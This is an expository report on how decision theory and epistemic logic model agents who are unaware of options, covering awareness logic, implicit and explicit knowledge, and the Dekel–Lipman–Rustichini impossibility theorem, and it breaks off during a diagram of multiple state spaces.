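# Unawareness in Decision Theory and Epistemic Logic: Preferences over Options an Agent Cannot Conceive

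## What is it to be unaware of an option?

In decision theory and epistemic logic, an agent is unaware of a proposition or an option if they cannot entertain it. This differs from doubt, since someone who doubts whether it will rain already has rain in mind. Decision theorists study how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options, and epistemic logicians use formal languages to study knowledge and belief. Both fields long worked with idealised agents who were aware of every relevant possibility. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published the first formal model of awareness in 1988 (Schipper, *Unawareness*, 2014), and economists took up the subject in the following decade. Most of the philosophical work is more recent.

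*Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont 2017) describes a man called Hal who will buy a smartphone in six months, when three phones, x, y and z, will be on sale. Hal knows about x and y but has never heard of z. The paper contrasts this with a version in which the buyer has heard of all three phones but does not yet know their prices or technical specifications.

Neither buyer can say today which phone he will want most, but the uncertain buyer can list the facts he is missing. He can look up the price of z, or decide now to take z if it turns out cheaper than x. Hal can do neither, because both require him to think of z. He cannot search for z, though he might come across it while browsing phones.

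*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) makes the same distinction. An uncertain agent can conceive of an event but does not know whether it obtains, while for an unaware agent the event is not even "present to mind", a phrase from the economists Modica and Rustichini. Schipper adds unawareness to an older scale of ignorance. Under risk, an agent conceives of all the relevant contingencies and can assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she conceives of them all but struggles to assign them probabilities. Under unawareness, she does not conceive of some of them.

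Hal is unaware of z, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. A person who is certain that z will not be on sale has thought about z and ruled it out. Holliday's model helps to distinguish the two cases with a symmetry condition, under which an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. Someone who gives "z will be on sale" probability zero gives "z will not be on sale" probability one, and so has both events in mind, while Hal has neither in mind.

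Unawareness is also different from false belief. Holliday imagines an investor who is convinced that he knows a firm is profitable, when in fact the firm is losing money and hiding it by fraud. The investor is aware of the idea that the firm is profitable, and he falsely believes it. He may also be unaware that such a sophisticated fraud is possible, which may be part of why he is confident.

### Thinking of something, and being able to think of it

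This report has so far used "aware" in two senses, which de Canson separates in *On Algebra Relativisation*. On the occurrence account, an agent is aware of what she is actively thinking about when she decides. On the intelligibility account, she is aware of whatever she can understand or articulate, whether or not she is thinking about it.

Richard Bradley uses the occurrence account, which covers several kinds of unawareness. Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) collects his examples: a traveller does not know that a bus runs to a certain town because she has never been there, another person has heard of something but fails to recall it, and a third has deliberately left a possibility out of her deliberation. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson add the more extreme case of the early industrialists, who could not have considered a global greenhouse effect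 because it was well beyond the science of their day. They propose that an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision immediately, without gathering evidence or reflecting further.

The three standards give different verdicts on these cases:

| Case | Is she thinking of it now? | Is she able to understand or articulate it? | Could she factor it in at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
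| A possibility she has forgotten for the moment | Unaware | Aware | Unaware |
| A possibility she has set aside on purpose | Unaware | Aware | Aware |
| A bus to a town she has never visited | Unaware | Aware | Unaware |
| The greenhouse effect, for an early industrialist | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |

The traveller counts as aware in the middle column because she understands every word of "a bus runs there", even if the thought has never occurred to her. Only the industrialist is unaware on every standard. "Cannot conceive" is thus the strongest condition, because someone who cannot conceive of something is not thinking of it and could not factor it in, while a person may fail to think of many things she could conceive of.

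De Canson argues for the intelligibility account. What an agent is thinking about changes from minute to minute, and philosophers who model her with probabilities usually want to capture something more durable that bears on how she should decide across a range of situations. An agent ought to consider all the relevant possibilities available to her, and forgetting one does not make it unavailable. Steele and Stefánsson start from the decision itself. A forgotten contingency is missing from the agent's reasoning just as an inconceivable one is, and they doubt that there is a sharp line between the two.

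Their broad notion seems good enough for predicting what Hal will do today, because he will not ask for z whether he forgot it or never heard of it. The difference matters much more for what he prefers. If he has forgotten z, he may have ranked it against x last year, and he could still hold that ranking, much as people keep their beliefs while they sleep. Mahtani argues along these lines that people hold attitudes towards many things they are not thinking about. Her traveller would accept or refuse a bet on the bus as soon as someone offered it. She does not extend the claim to radically new concepts, which she sets aside as controversial, so the cases in the bottom row remain the hard ones.

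Hal's own position depends on what z is like. He knows what a phone is, so if z differs from x and y only in screen size, he could describe such a phone without suspecting that anyone will sell one. His case is then close to the traveller's. If z uses a technology he has no concept of, his case is like that of the industrialists. Piermont's formal model covers both cases because it specifies only the set of objects Hal is aware of at a given time, not why z is missing from that set.

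### States, acts and knowledge

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses the case of a person with an appointment to keep, who can walk or take a bus:

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Very late, and the fare is spent | Early, and the fare is spent |
| Walk | Slightly late, at no cost | Slightly late, at no cost |

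The columns are *states*, the different ways the relevant part of the world might be. Exactly one state is actual. An *event* is a set of states. "The traffic is light" contains only the right-hand column, and "the traffic is heavy or light" contains both columns. The cells hold *consequences*. Each row is an *act*, which the statistician Leonard Savage defined in 1954 as a function from states to consequences. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) sets out his framework. An option is anything the agent could choose, and an act represents it formally.

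An uncertain agent, like the buyer, does not know which column of the table is actual, whereas an unaware agent's table is missing a column or a row, as Hal's is missing the row for z. Steele and Stefánsson give an example with both gaps, loosely based on Australian pest control in the 1920s. A conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, or to go on uprooting the plant by hand. She is unsure whether the moth will eat the cactus, and her table has a column for each answer. But it has no column in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself, and no row for a targeted chemical treatment.

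Knowledge is also defined in terms of states. In each state the agent considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them. In the notation of *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), P(ω) is the set of states she considers possible when the actual state is ω, and she knows the event E at ω if P(ω) ⊆ E. If a reliable traffic report has ruled out heavy traffic, only the right-hand column remains, and the person with the appointment knows that the traffic is light. Without the report, both columns remain, and she knows only that the traffic is heavy or light.

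This definition makes every agent *logically omniscient*, meaning she knows all logical truths and everything that follows from what she knows. If she knows E, and E entails F, then P(ω) ⊆ E and E ⊆ F, so P(ω) ⊆ F, and she knows F.

The result is strange for an agent who lacks the relevant concepts, as an example from Holliday shows. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that lets players base their moves on a shared signal. Someone who knows that Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium therefore counts as knowing that they will play a correlated equilibrium, even if she has never heard of one. Likewise, if z suits Hal better than x in every state he considers possible, he counts as knowing that it does. Piermont, following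 Fagin and Halpern, calls this *implicit knowledge* and reserves *explicit knowledge* for things the agent implicitly knows and is also aware of.

When an agent does not know which state is actual, the standard rule is to choose the act with the highest *expected utility*, which is found by multiplying the value of each consequence by the probability of its state and adding the results along the act's row. Suppose that light traffic has a probability of 0.7, and that the values are 10 for arriving early by bus, 0 for arriving very late by bus and 6 for walking. The bus has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and walking has 6, so she should take the bus. If she had never heard of the bus, she would have calculated only the 6 and walked, without making any arithmetical error.

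### Preference, indifference and incomparability

Economists build the theory of preference from one relation, "at least as good as". Hal *strictly prefers* phone x to phone y if he holds that x is at least as good as y but does not hold that y is at least as good as x. He is *indifferent* if he holds that each is at least as good as the other, meaning that he judges them equally good. The phones are *incomparable* for him if he has considered both and holds neither to be at least as good as the other. Perhaps x has a much better camera and y protects his privacy much better, and he has no way to weigh one against the other.

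Hal may pick either phone whether he is indifferent between x and y or finds them incomparable, but a small sweetener distinguishes the two cases. He surely prefers x plus one dollar to x alone. If he is indifferent between x and y, he must then also prefer x plus one dollar to y. If he finds them incomparable, he may still have no preference, because one dollar is unlikely to settle a choice between a camera and his privacy. The same may be true if the dollar is added to y instead.

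The test assumes that Hal's preferences are consistent enough that, if he finds two phones equally good, he prefers any improvement on one to the other. If an improvement doesn't tip his preference, he might also have a ranking but be unsure what his own ranking is. Still, the test shows that indifference is a definite judgement, which Hal can make only about phones he has compared.

Standard decision theory excludes incomparability by assuming that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. Completeness is part of the first axiom that Svetlova and van Elst list for expected utility, and Piermont writes it into his logic as a statement about all pairs of objects. Svetlova and van Elst point out that in the standard framework the agent may not know which state will occur, but she has complete knowledge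 of the possibilities. Bradley regards the theory as essentially correct only where agents are aware of all their options and of everything relevant to evaluating them, and can judge precisely how probable and desirable these things are.

Steele and Stefánsson see this as a stage in a longer development. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities and outcomes as given and let only the agent's desires vary. Savage let the probabilities depend on the agent as well, but the list of states and outcomes was still fixed independently of the agent.

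Applying the theory only to the phones Hal knows, x and y, would leave out z, which he will be able to buy in six months. His preferences over x and y may well be complete, but they do not settle where z ranks. He has not judged z better than x, worse, or equally good, nor does he find the two incomparable, which would require having considered both. The one-dollar test cannot be used here, because offering him z with a dollar attached would mean telling him about z, and he would then no longer be unaware of it. Piermont writes that Hal is unaware of z and so, naturally, of any preferences regarding it. This wording is equally consistent with Hal having a ranking of z that he cannot access and with his having no ranking of it at all.

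## How does awareness logic separate implicit from explicit knowledge?

Computer scientists in the 1980s faced a question about belief similar to whether Hal has a hidden ranking of z or no ranking. Standard epistemic logic makes agents logically omniscient, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and it was unclear in what sense they believe all these consequences.

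Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguishes an agent's fairly small set of explicit beliefs from an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes everything that follows from the explicit ones. Someone who explicitly believes that a shop opens at nine and that it is now eight implicitly believes that the shop has not opened yet. She also implicitly believes that either the shop has not opened yet or the moon is made of cheese, although she has never thought of this.

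In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) took up this distinction and proposed several logics for agents who are not logically omniscient. One extends Levesque's logic to several agents, who can have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Another treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and these clusters can contradict each other. The logic that became the standard model of unawareness is based on the simpler idea that an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it.

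### Adding an awareness set to each world

Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, restate this *logic of general awareness*. A model for one agent has four parts:

- a set of *worlds*, which play the role that states play in a decision table;
- a *valuation*, which fixes the atomic propositions (the simplest sentences of the language) that are true at each world;
- an *accessibility relation*, which links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there;
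- an *awareness set* for each world, which lists the formulas the agent is aware of there.

The first three parts make up an ordinary model of knowledge, and the awareness set is Fagin and Halpern's addition. With φ standing for any formula, the logic has three operators:

- L(φ), "the agent implicitly knows φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it.
- A(φ), "the agent is aware of φ", is true at a world if φ belongs to the awareness set there.
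- K(φ), "the agent explicitly knows φ", is true at a world if L(φ) and A(φ) are both true there.

The axioms for L are those of ordinary epistemic logic. Awareness appears in only one axiom, which restates the definition that K(φ) holds exactly when L(φ) and A(φ) both hold. Other axioms depend on the accessibility relation. If every world is accessible from itself, whatever the agent implicitly knows is true, and dropping this requirement turns the logic of knowledge into a logic of belief. Halpern and Rêgo report that the axioms are sound and complete, meaning they prove all the formulas that are true at every world of every such model, and no others.

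Two worlds are enough to model Hal, and each is accessible from itself and from the other. In world 1, phone x will cost less than phone y, and in world 2 it will not. In both worlds, z has a long battery life. Hal's awareness set is the same in both worlds. It contains every formula about x and y but none that mentions z.

| Sentence | World 1 | World 2 | Does Hal implicitly know it? | Is he aware of it? | Does he explicitly know it? |
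|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x will cost less than y | True | False | No | Yes | No |
| x will cost less than y, or it will not | True | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| z has a long battery life | True | True | Yes | No | No |
| z has a long battery life, or it does not | True | True | Yes | No | No |

Hal does not explicitly know how the prices of x and y compare because the comparison differs between his two worlds. The two worlds match on z's battery, but he has no explicit knowledge of it because he is unaware of z. The last row is a tautology. In an ordinary model, Hal would know it simply because it is true at every world. Here he does not explicitly know it, because he would have to think of z to consider it.

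Halpern and Pucella stress in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that a model of this kind gives the modeller's view of the situation. A model drawn from Hal's own point of view would contain no proposition about z, so his implicit knowledge of the battery is not a thought at the back of his mind.

### What remains of logical omniscience

Suppose an agent explicitly knows p and explicitly knows "if p then q". She then implicitly knows both and, since implicit knowledge includes all its own consequences, q as well. Only one condition for explicit knowledge of q is left, which is that she is aware of it:

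K(p) and K(if p then q) and A(q) together imply K(q).

The inference fails without A(q), because an awareness set can contain "if p then q" and leave out q. It is hard to see how lacking a concept could put someone in that position, since she would have to grasp the conditional without grasping q. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, points out that closure under implication returns if the awareness set always contains the parts of the formulas in it. Awareness of "if p then q" then guarantees awareness of q, so A(q) no longer has to be assumed separately.

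When an agent lacks certain concepts, awareness logic blocks only inferences that introduce those concepts. Suppose Hal explicitly knows that x has a good camera. It follows that x has a good camera or z has a long battery life, but he does not explicitly know this, because he is not aware of the second half. Likewise, the person in Holliday's example who has never heard of correlated equilibria does not explicitly know that Ann and Bob will play one.

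But such an agent is still logically omniscient within her own vocabulary. She explicitly knows every tautology she can formulate and every consequence of her knowledge that she can formulate.

### Which formulas belong in an awareness set?

Fagin and Halpern's basic logic puts no restriction on awareness sets. An agent can be aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p". This freedom lets "aware" stand for quite different things. Halpern and Rêgo mention two readings, on which an agent is aware of a formula if she is familiar with all the atomic propositions in it, or if she can compute whether it is true within a certain time. Conditions that suit one reading can be wrong for the other:

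| Condition on the awareness set | If the agent lacks concepts | If the agent has limited computing power |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the parts of every formula in it (*closure under subformulas*) | Plausible, since grasping "p or q" requires grasping p | Implausible, since she can see at once that a huge number is prime or not prime without being able to work out which |
| It contains exactly the formulas built from the atomic propositions she is aware of (*generation by atomic propositions*) | Plausible, since she has every concept the formula needs | Implausible, since a long formula may defeat her even if each part is easy |
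| It is the same at every world she considers possible | Plausible if she can tell which concepts she has | Plausible if she can tell which questions she can answer |

Halpern and Pucella recommend generating awareness from atomic propositions when agents lack concepts, and Hal's awareness set meets this condition. The modeller can also apply it easily, by deciding only which atomic propositions the agent is aware of. Halpern and Rêgo add that several standard models from economics, including those that give each vocabulary its own state space, amount to special cases of Fagin and Halpern's logic in which atomic propositions generate awareness and agents know what they are aware of.

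Giordani notes that if awareness is generated by atomic propositions and the agent implicitly knows what she does not implicitly know, awareness can be defined in terms of explicit knowledge alone: she is aware of p exactly when she explicitly knows p or explicitly knows that she does not explicitly know it. Suppose she is aware of p. If she implicitly knows p, she explicitly knows it. If she does not, she implicitly knows that she does not, and therefore implicitly knows that she does not explicitly know p. She is also aware of the sentence "I do not explicitly know p", because its only atomic proposition is p, so she explicitly knows it. Conversely, explicit knowledge of either sentence requires awareness of p.

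The definition distinguishes unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. Hal does not explicitly know whether x will cost less than y, and he explicitly knows that he does not. He also lacks explicit knowledge of z's battery, but he cannot explicitly know that he lacks it, because he would have to be aware of z. Halpern and Rêgo added quantifiers to the logic so that an agent could know that she is unaware of something without knowing what it is.

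### Is awareness all that implicit knowledge lacks?

Giordani objects that a person can understand a sentence which follows from her beliefs and still be unsure whether it is true. For example, a mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may be trying to find out whether a certain sentence follows from them. She is aware of the sentence, since she is working on it. If it does follow, it is true at every world where the axioms are true, so she implicitly believes it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she then also explicitly believes it, even though she has not yet worked out whether it follows.

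The definition also has trouble with inconsistent beliefs. The logician Gottlob Frege built his theory of arithmetic partly on an axiom, Law V, which turned out to entail a contradiction. Law V is therefore true at no world, so if Frege considered at least one world possible, he could not have believed it even implicitly. Allowing agents who consider no world possible does not solve the problem. If Frege explicitly believed Law V, he implicitly believed the contradiction that follows from it, and if he was aware of that contradiction, he explicitly believed it too. Giordani concludes that in this logic Frege could never have explicitly believed Law V, although he did. The case is about belief rather than knowledge because nobody can know a falsehood.

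A defender of the definition can reply that the mathematician is not "aware" of her sentence in the computational sense, because she cannot yet work out whether it is true. The modeller can then leave the sentence out of her awareness set, so that she no longer counts as believing it. This gives the right verdict, but it changes the meaning of awareness. She can entertain the sentence, so if awareness means the ability to entertain something, it cannot also record which proofs she has found.

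Giordani's mathematician example does not affect the conclusion about Hal, which depends only on the claim that explicit knowledge requires awareness. The example shows that implicit knowledge and awareness together are not enough for explicit knowledge, but it gives no reason to doubt that awareness is necessary.

His second objection, which is closer to Hal's case, is that in awareness logic an agent can implicitly believe something unconnected with anything she explicitly believes. Levesque meant implicit beliefs to include the consequences of explicit ones, and Giordani wants every implicit belief to be such a consequence. He proves that a modeller can make the agent implicitly believe any atomic proposition outside the awareness set just by making it true at all the accessible worlds. In the two-world model, nothing Hal believes about x and y implies that z has a long battery life. He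 implicitly knows it only because the modeller made it true at both worlds.

Giordani mentions one solution, which is to drop the idea that all implicit knowledge follows from explicit knowledge. This is consistent and fits Piermont's use of the term, but it makes implicit knowledge a much weaker guide to the agent's mind.

Giordani prefers to start from explicit belief. He gives the agent a database of sentences she actively holds true, and she implicitly believes whatever is true in every world where the whole database is true. Hal would not implicitly believe that z has a long battery life, since his database does not imply it. He would still implicitly believe that z either has a long battery life or does not, because a tautology follows from anything.

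In this logic an agent is aware of a sentence if she explicitly believes it, explicitly believes its negation, or explicitly recognises that she believes neither. The mathematician is aware of her unproved sentence in the third way. But the definition may be too narrow for some purposes. The traveller who understands "a bus runs there" but has never considered it would count as unaware of it, although she is aware of it on de Canson's intelligibility account.

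Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, a revision of his 1984 Stanford thesis, models belief without possible worlds. As Halpern and Pucella describe it, an agent starts with a fixed set of sentences and believes whatever she can derive from them with her own rules of inference. The rules are sound, so they never derive a falsehood from truths, but they may be too weak to derive every consequence. The mathematician would then fail to believe her sentence because her rules cannot derive it.

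If sentences and rules are enough, it is unclear what the worlds in awareness logic add. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that strengthens this doubt. For any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model in which the agent explicitly knows exactly those sentences. The model is almost trivial to build. It has a single world, the agent considers no world possible, and her awareness set is the list. Because there is no accessible world where a sentence could be false, she implicitly knows every sentence, so the awareness set alone determines what she explicitly knows.

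One reply is that the construction requires an agent who considers nothing possible, not even the actual world. Halpern and Pucella show that once she must consider at least one world possible, everything she explicitly knows must be true together at some world, so she cannot know both p and not-p. Another reply is that the construction allows the awareness set to be any list of formulas. If atomic propositions generate the set, then it fixes only the agent's vocabulary, and the worlds she considers possible determine what she knows within it.

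Awareness logic also distinguishes an agent who is unaware of a claim from one who is aware of it but doesn't know whether it is true. A list of their beliefs about the claim does not show this difference. "z has a long battery life" would be missing from Hal's list, but also from the list of a buyer who has heard of z and knows nothing about its battery. To tell which of them is unaware, one would have to look at their other beliefs, such as any they have about their own ignorance.

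### Impossible worlds and algorithms

Halpern and Pucella compare awareness with two other ways of avoiding logical omniscience. In models of *algorithmic knowledge*, the agent has an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for a given sentence, and she knows the sentence if it returns "Yes". This works well when the modeller knows how the agent computes. Their example is an eavesdropper who intercepts encrypted messages and can read only those for which she has the key. An algorithm can search for a way to extract a given message from what she has intercepted. If her method is unknown or unimportant, an awareness set is more convenient, since the modeller can include the message wherever she has managed to read it. An algorithm can also represent Hal's unawareness by first checking whether he has the vocabulary for a sentence and then whether it is true at all his worlds.

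*Impossible worlds* are worlds where the laws of logic may fail. Suppose Alice does not know whether a large number is prime. It is natural to say she considers two worlds possible, one where it is prime and one where it is not. Only one is logically possible, but she cannot tell which. This represents her as undecided, unlike an awareness set that leaves the sentence out, and the same could be done for Giordani's mathematician. For an agent who lacks a concept, the modeller can use worlds where neither a sentence nor its negation is true. Halpern and Pucella suggest that an impossible-worlds model may capture the agent's own view better than an awareness model, which gives the modeller's view.

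The choice between awareness and impossible worlds matters more once probabilities are added. In an awareness model, probabilities attach to ordinary worlds. Both of Hal's worlds give z a long battery life, so "z has a long battery life" has a probability of 1, even though he has never heard of z. Halpern and Pucella find this acceptable if the number is an objective probability, but not if it is meant to be the agent's own estimate. With impossible worlds, the sentence and its negation can both be untrue in every world Hal considers possible, and each then has a probability of 0. This distinguishes Hal from someone who has ruled out a long battery life and gives the negation a probability of 1. However, it violates the usual requirement in decision theory that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

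### When the reasons are out of view

A person can also be aware of a conclusion but unaware of the only reasons for it. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, use a geometry exam to show that Fagin and Halpern's definition gives the wrong answer in this case. The exam asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. It is, and the last step of the proof combines three facts: two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite equal sides are equal, and these two angles add up to 60 degrees. A student needs the exterior angle theorem to get the sum of 60 degrees.

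Two students have learned all the geometry they need to answer an exam question, so both implicitly know the answer. One is aware of every fact in the proof, but the other is unaware of the exterior-angle theorem during the exam, so it never occurs to her that the two angles add up to 60 degrees. She is aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees" because the question contains it, so on Fagin and Halpern's definition she explicitly knows the answer, even though she cannot work it out.

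Kubono and Tojo's solution is to count some extra worlds as possible from her point of view. They call two worlds *awareness-indistinguishable* for an agent if her awareness set is the same in both and every atomic proposition she is aware of has the same truth value in both. Their model of the exam has three worlds, and the facts about the sides and the equal angles hold in all of them:

| World | The two angles add up to 60° | The angle is 30° |
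|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | True | True |
| v | False | True |
| u | False | False |

The ordinary accessibility relation links w only to itself, so both students implicitly know the answer there. It links v and u to each other, because without the sum of 60 degrees neither student could tell whether the angle is 30. The student who is aware of everything can tell w from v, but the other student cannot, because the two worlds differ only in the sum she is unaware of. She can therefore reach v from w by awareness-indistinguishability, and u from v by ordinary accessibility.

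In the new logic, an agent explicitly knows a sentence if she is aware of it and it is true at every world she can reach by any chain of such steps. The first student explicitly knows the answer, but the second does not, because the angle is not 30 degrees at u. Explicit knowledge still implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together no longer guarantee it unless the agent is aware of every atomic proposition.

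Hal could be in the second student's position. Suppose the launch of z will force the shop to cut the price of x, and he implicitly knows both that z will be launched and that the price cut will follow. He can think about the price of x, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition he explicitly knows that the shop will cut it, although the only reason for the cut is a phone he has never heard of. Kubono and Tojo's definition can avoid this result if the model includes a world where z is not launched but the shop cuts the price anyway, and another where neither happens. Hal can then lack knowledge about x because he is unaware of z, even though he has the vocabulary for every sentence about x.

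This does not help Giordani's mathematician if she is trying to prove a truth of logic. Such a sentence is true at every world, so no chain of steps leads to a world where it is false, and she still explicitly knows it as soon as she is aware of it. The exam example works only because Kubono and Tojo do not treat the theorems of geometry as logical truths. They also set aside limits on computation, such as those of a chess player who knows all the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

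According to Kubono and Tojo, some of an agent's implicit knowledge becomes explicit as soon as she is aware of the sentence she implicitly knows, but in other cases she must first become aware of further propositions. Hal can already think about the price of x, so drawing his attention to it would not help. If he became aware of the launch of z, he could tell the actual world from the one where z is not launched, and he would then explicitly know about the price cut. Their operation adds the launch to his awareness set and changes nothing else in the model, so Hal would know that z is coming as soon as he could think of it. A real customer who first hears of a phone would usually still have to find out whether it will be launched.

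## Why does an ordinary model of knowledge leave no room for unawareness?

Fagin and Halpern modelled unawareness by adding an awareness set to an ordinary model of knowledge. Some economists hoped to represent an unaware agent without this addition. They already described an agent's knowledge by listing, for each state, the states she considers possible there, and they thought a suitable list might be enough.

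Economists usually model knowledge by *partitioning* states into groups. The agent can tell states apart if they are in different groups, but not if they are in the same group. The partition guarantees *negative introspection*, which means that whenever she does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. If she fails to know E at one state, she fails to know it at every state in the same group, and those are the only states she considers possible.

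Negative introspection is a reasonable assumption for an agent who is in doubt, but not for one who is unaware. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a person who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations could rule out the driveway he wants. He does not know that the regulations rule it out, but it would be absurd to say, as negative introspection requires, that he knows he does not know this. A model of unawareness therefore has to give up partitions, and the three economists asked whether that is enough.

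One of their examples, adapted from John Geanakoplos, suggests at first that it is. On a quiet night, Sherlock Holmes works out that nobody has broken in, because the dog would have barked at a human intruder and the cat would have howled at a strange dog. Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence:

| Actual state | What Watson hears | States he considers possible |
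|---|---|---|
| Human intruder | The dog barks | Human intruder |
| Dog intruder | The cat howls | Dog intruder |
| No intruder | Nothing | All three |

On the quiet night, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know it, because he considers it possible that a human broke in, in which case he would know. He seems never to have thought about the matter.

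A problem arises when the model treats Watson's own unawareness as an event. Suppose he counts as unaware of an event when he does not know it, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every level. He is unaware of the human intruder only on the quiet night, so "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is the same set of states as "there was no intruder". Watson does not know in any state that there was no intruder, and in every state he knows that he does not know it. He therefore counts as aware of this event, and so as aware that he is unaware of the human intruder. Dekel and colleagues accept that he might know there is something he is unaware of, but find it unreasonable that he could tell exactly what it is.

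### The theorem and its proof

Their theorem covers every model with a single set of states Ω and two operators. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows the event E, and U(E) is the set where she is unaware of it. The symbol ¬ picks out the remaining states, so ¬K(E) contains the states where she does not know E. The theorem uses four conditions, which apply to every event E:

- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If she is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it.
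- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it.
- *Necessitation*: K(Ω) = Ω. She always knows the whole state space, which amounts to knowing whatever is true in every state.

Plausibility depends on what "unaware" means. A doctor working before anyone had heard of AIDS was unaware of it in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, but the question would already have made her aware of it.

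KU introspection is plausible whether or not the agent is aware of E. If she is aware of E, she cannot know that she is unaware of it, because she is not unaware of it. If she is unaware of E, knowing "I am unaware of E" would bring E to mind and make her aware of it. AU introspection has a similar motivation, since nobody can think about being unaware of E without thinking of E.

Dekel and colleagues prove that if all four conditions hold, U(E) is empty for every E, so the agent is never unaware of anything. The proof takes four steps:

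| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | AU introspection |
| U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) | Plausibility, applied to the event U(E) |
| ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) | By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω |
| ¬K(Ω) = ∅ | Necessitation |

Suppose Hal is unaware that phone z will go on sale. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of being unaware of it. Plausibility then implies that he does not know the statement "Hal does not know that he is unaware of the sale." But by KU introspection, that statement is true in every state. This contradicts necessitation, which requires Hal to know whatever is true in every state.

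Giving up necessitation alone does not help much. Ordinary models of knowledge are also *monotonic*, meaning that if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F). For example, an agent who knows that a phone costs 300 dollars also knows that it costs less than 400. The first three steps of the proof, which do not use necessitation, show that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), so an agent who is unaware of E does not know Ω. But every event F is a subset of Ω, so by monotonicity an agent who knew F would also know Ω. An agent who is unaware of even one event therefore knows nothing.

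Necessitation and monotonicity both follow from the usual definition of knowledge, on which the agent knows E at ω if P(ω), the set of states she considers possible there, lies inside E. Necessitation holds because P(ω) always lies inside Ω. Monotonicity is the part of logical omniscience that says she knows whatever follows from something she knows. No choice of P can therefore satisfy the other three conditions while leaving the agent unaware of anything.

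Watson's model leaves him unaware of something while satisfying two of those three conditions, plausibility and KU introspection, but it violates AU introspection. Dekel and colleagues conclude that AU introspection is the main source of the conflict with models built from P.

### Why one set of states is not enough

A modeller could give up both necessitation and monotonicity by specifying K directly instead of deriving it from P. Dekel and colleagues construct such a model with three states, a, b and c. It satisfies plausibility and both introspection conditions, and at c the agent is unaware of some events but not all. But her knowledge at c is very odd, because she knows that the actual state is a or c but not that it is a, b or c. She is also aware of the event {a} without knowing that the state is a or not a.

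*Weak necessitation* rules out such cases. Under this condition, an agent who is aware of a proposition knows obvious tautologies about it, such as "p or not p". In a single state space, every tautology corresponds to Ω, so the condition becomes ¬U(F) ⊆ K(Ω) for every event F. Equivalently, an agent who does not know Ω is unaware of every event. The first three steps of the proof show that an agent who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω, so she is unaware of every event and, by plausibility, knows nothing.

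Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions about how propositions correspond to sets of states:

- *Real states*: at every state, each proposition is either true or false, and obvious tautologies are true.
- *Event sufficiency*: if two propositions are true at exactly the same states, the agent knows one wherever she knows the other, and is aware of one wherever she is aware of the other.

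Hal's case shows the conflict. "x will cost less than y, or it will not" and "z has a long battery life, or it does not" are both true at every state, so by event sufficiency, Hal knows both or neither. If he knows both, he knows something about a phone he has never heard of, and if he knows neither, he misses an obvious truth about two phones he has been comparing. Fagin and Halpern's logic avoids this by giving up event sufficiency. An awareness set contains formulas rather than sets of states, so it can include one of these tautologies without the other.

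Dekel and colleagues think it is at least as natural to give up the assumption of real states. In an ordinary model, each state describes a way the world might be for both the analyst and the agent. If Hal is unaware of z, his descriptions should leave z out, so that sentences about z are neither true nor false in the states he considers possible. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with one complete state, which the agent is actually in, and one incomplete state, which he thinks he is in. He is unaware of exactly the propositions the incomplete state leaves open. Adapted versions of all their conditions hold in this model. They offer it only to show the limits of the theorem and do not claim that it is a useful model of unawareness.

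### A state space for each vocabulary

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a model of this kind for several agents. It has a separate state space for each vocabulary. For Hal, let p be "x will cost less than y" and q be "z has a long battery life". Two propositions give four spaces:

```
                     SPACE FOR p AND q
       p, q      p, not q      not p, q      not p, not q
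                    /                   \
          SPACE FOR p                   SPACE FOR q
          p      not p                  q      not q
                    \                   /
                        EMPTY SPACE
                      one blank state
```

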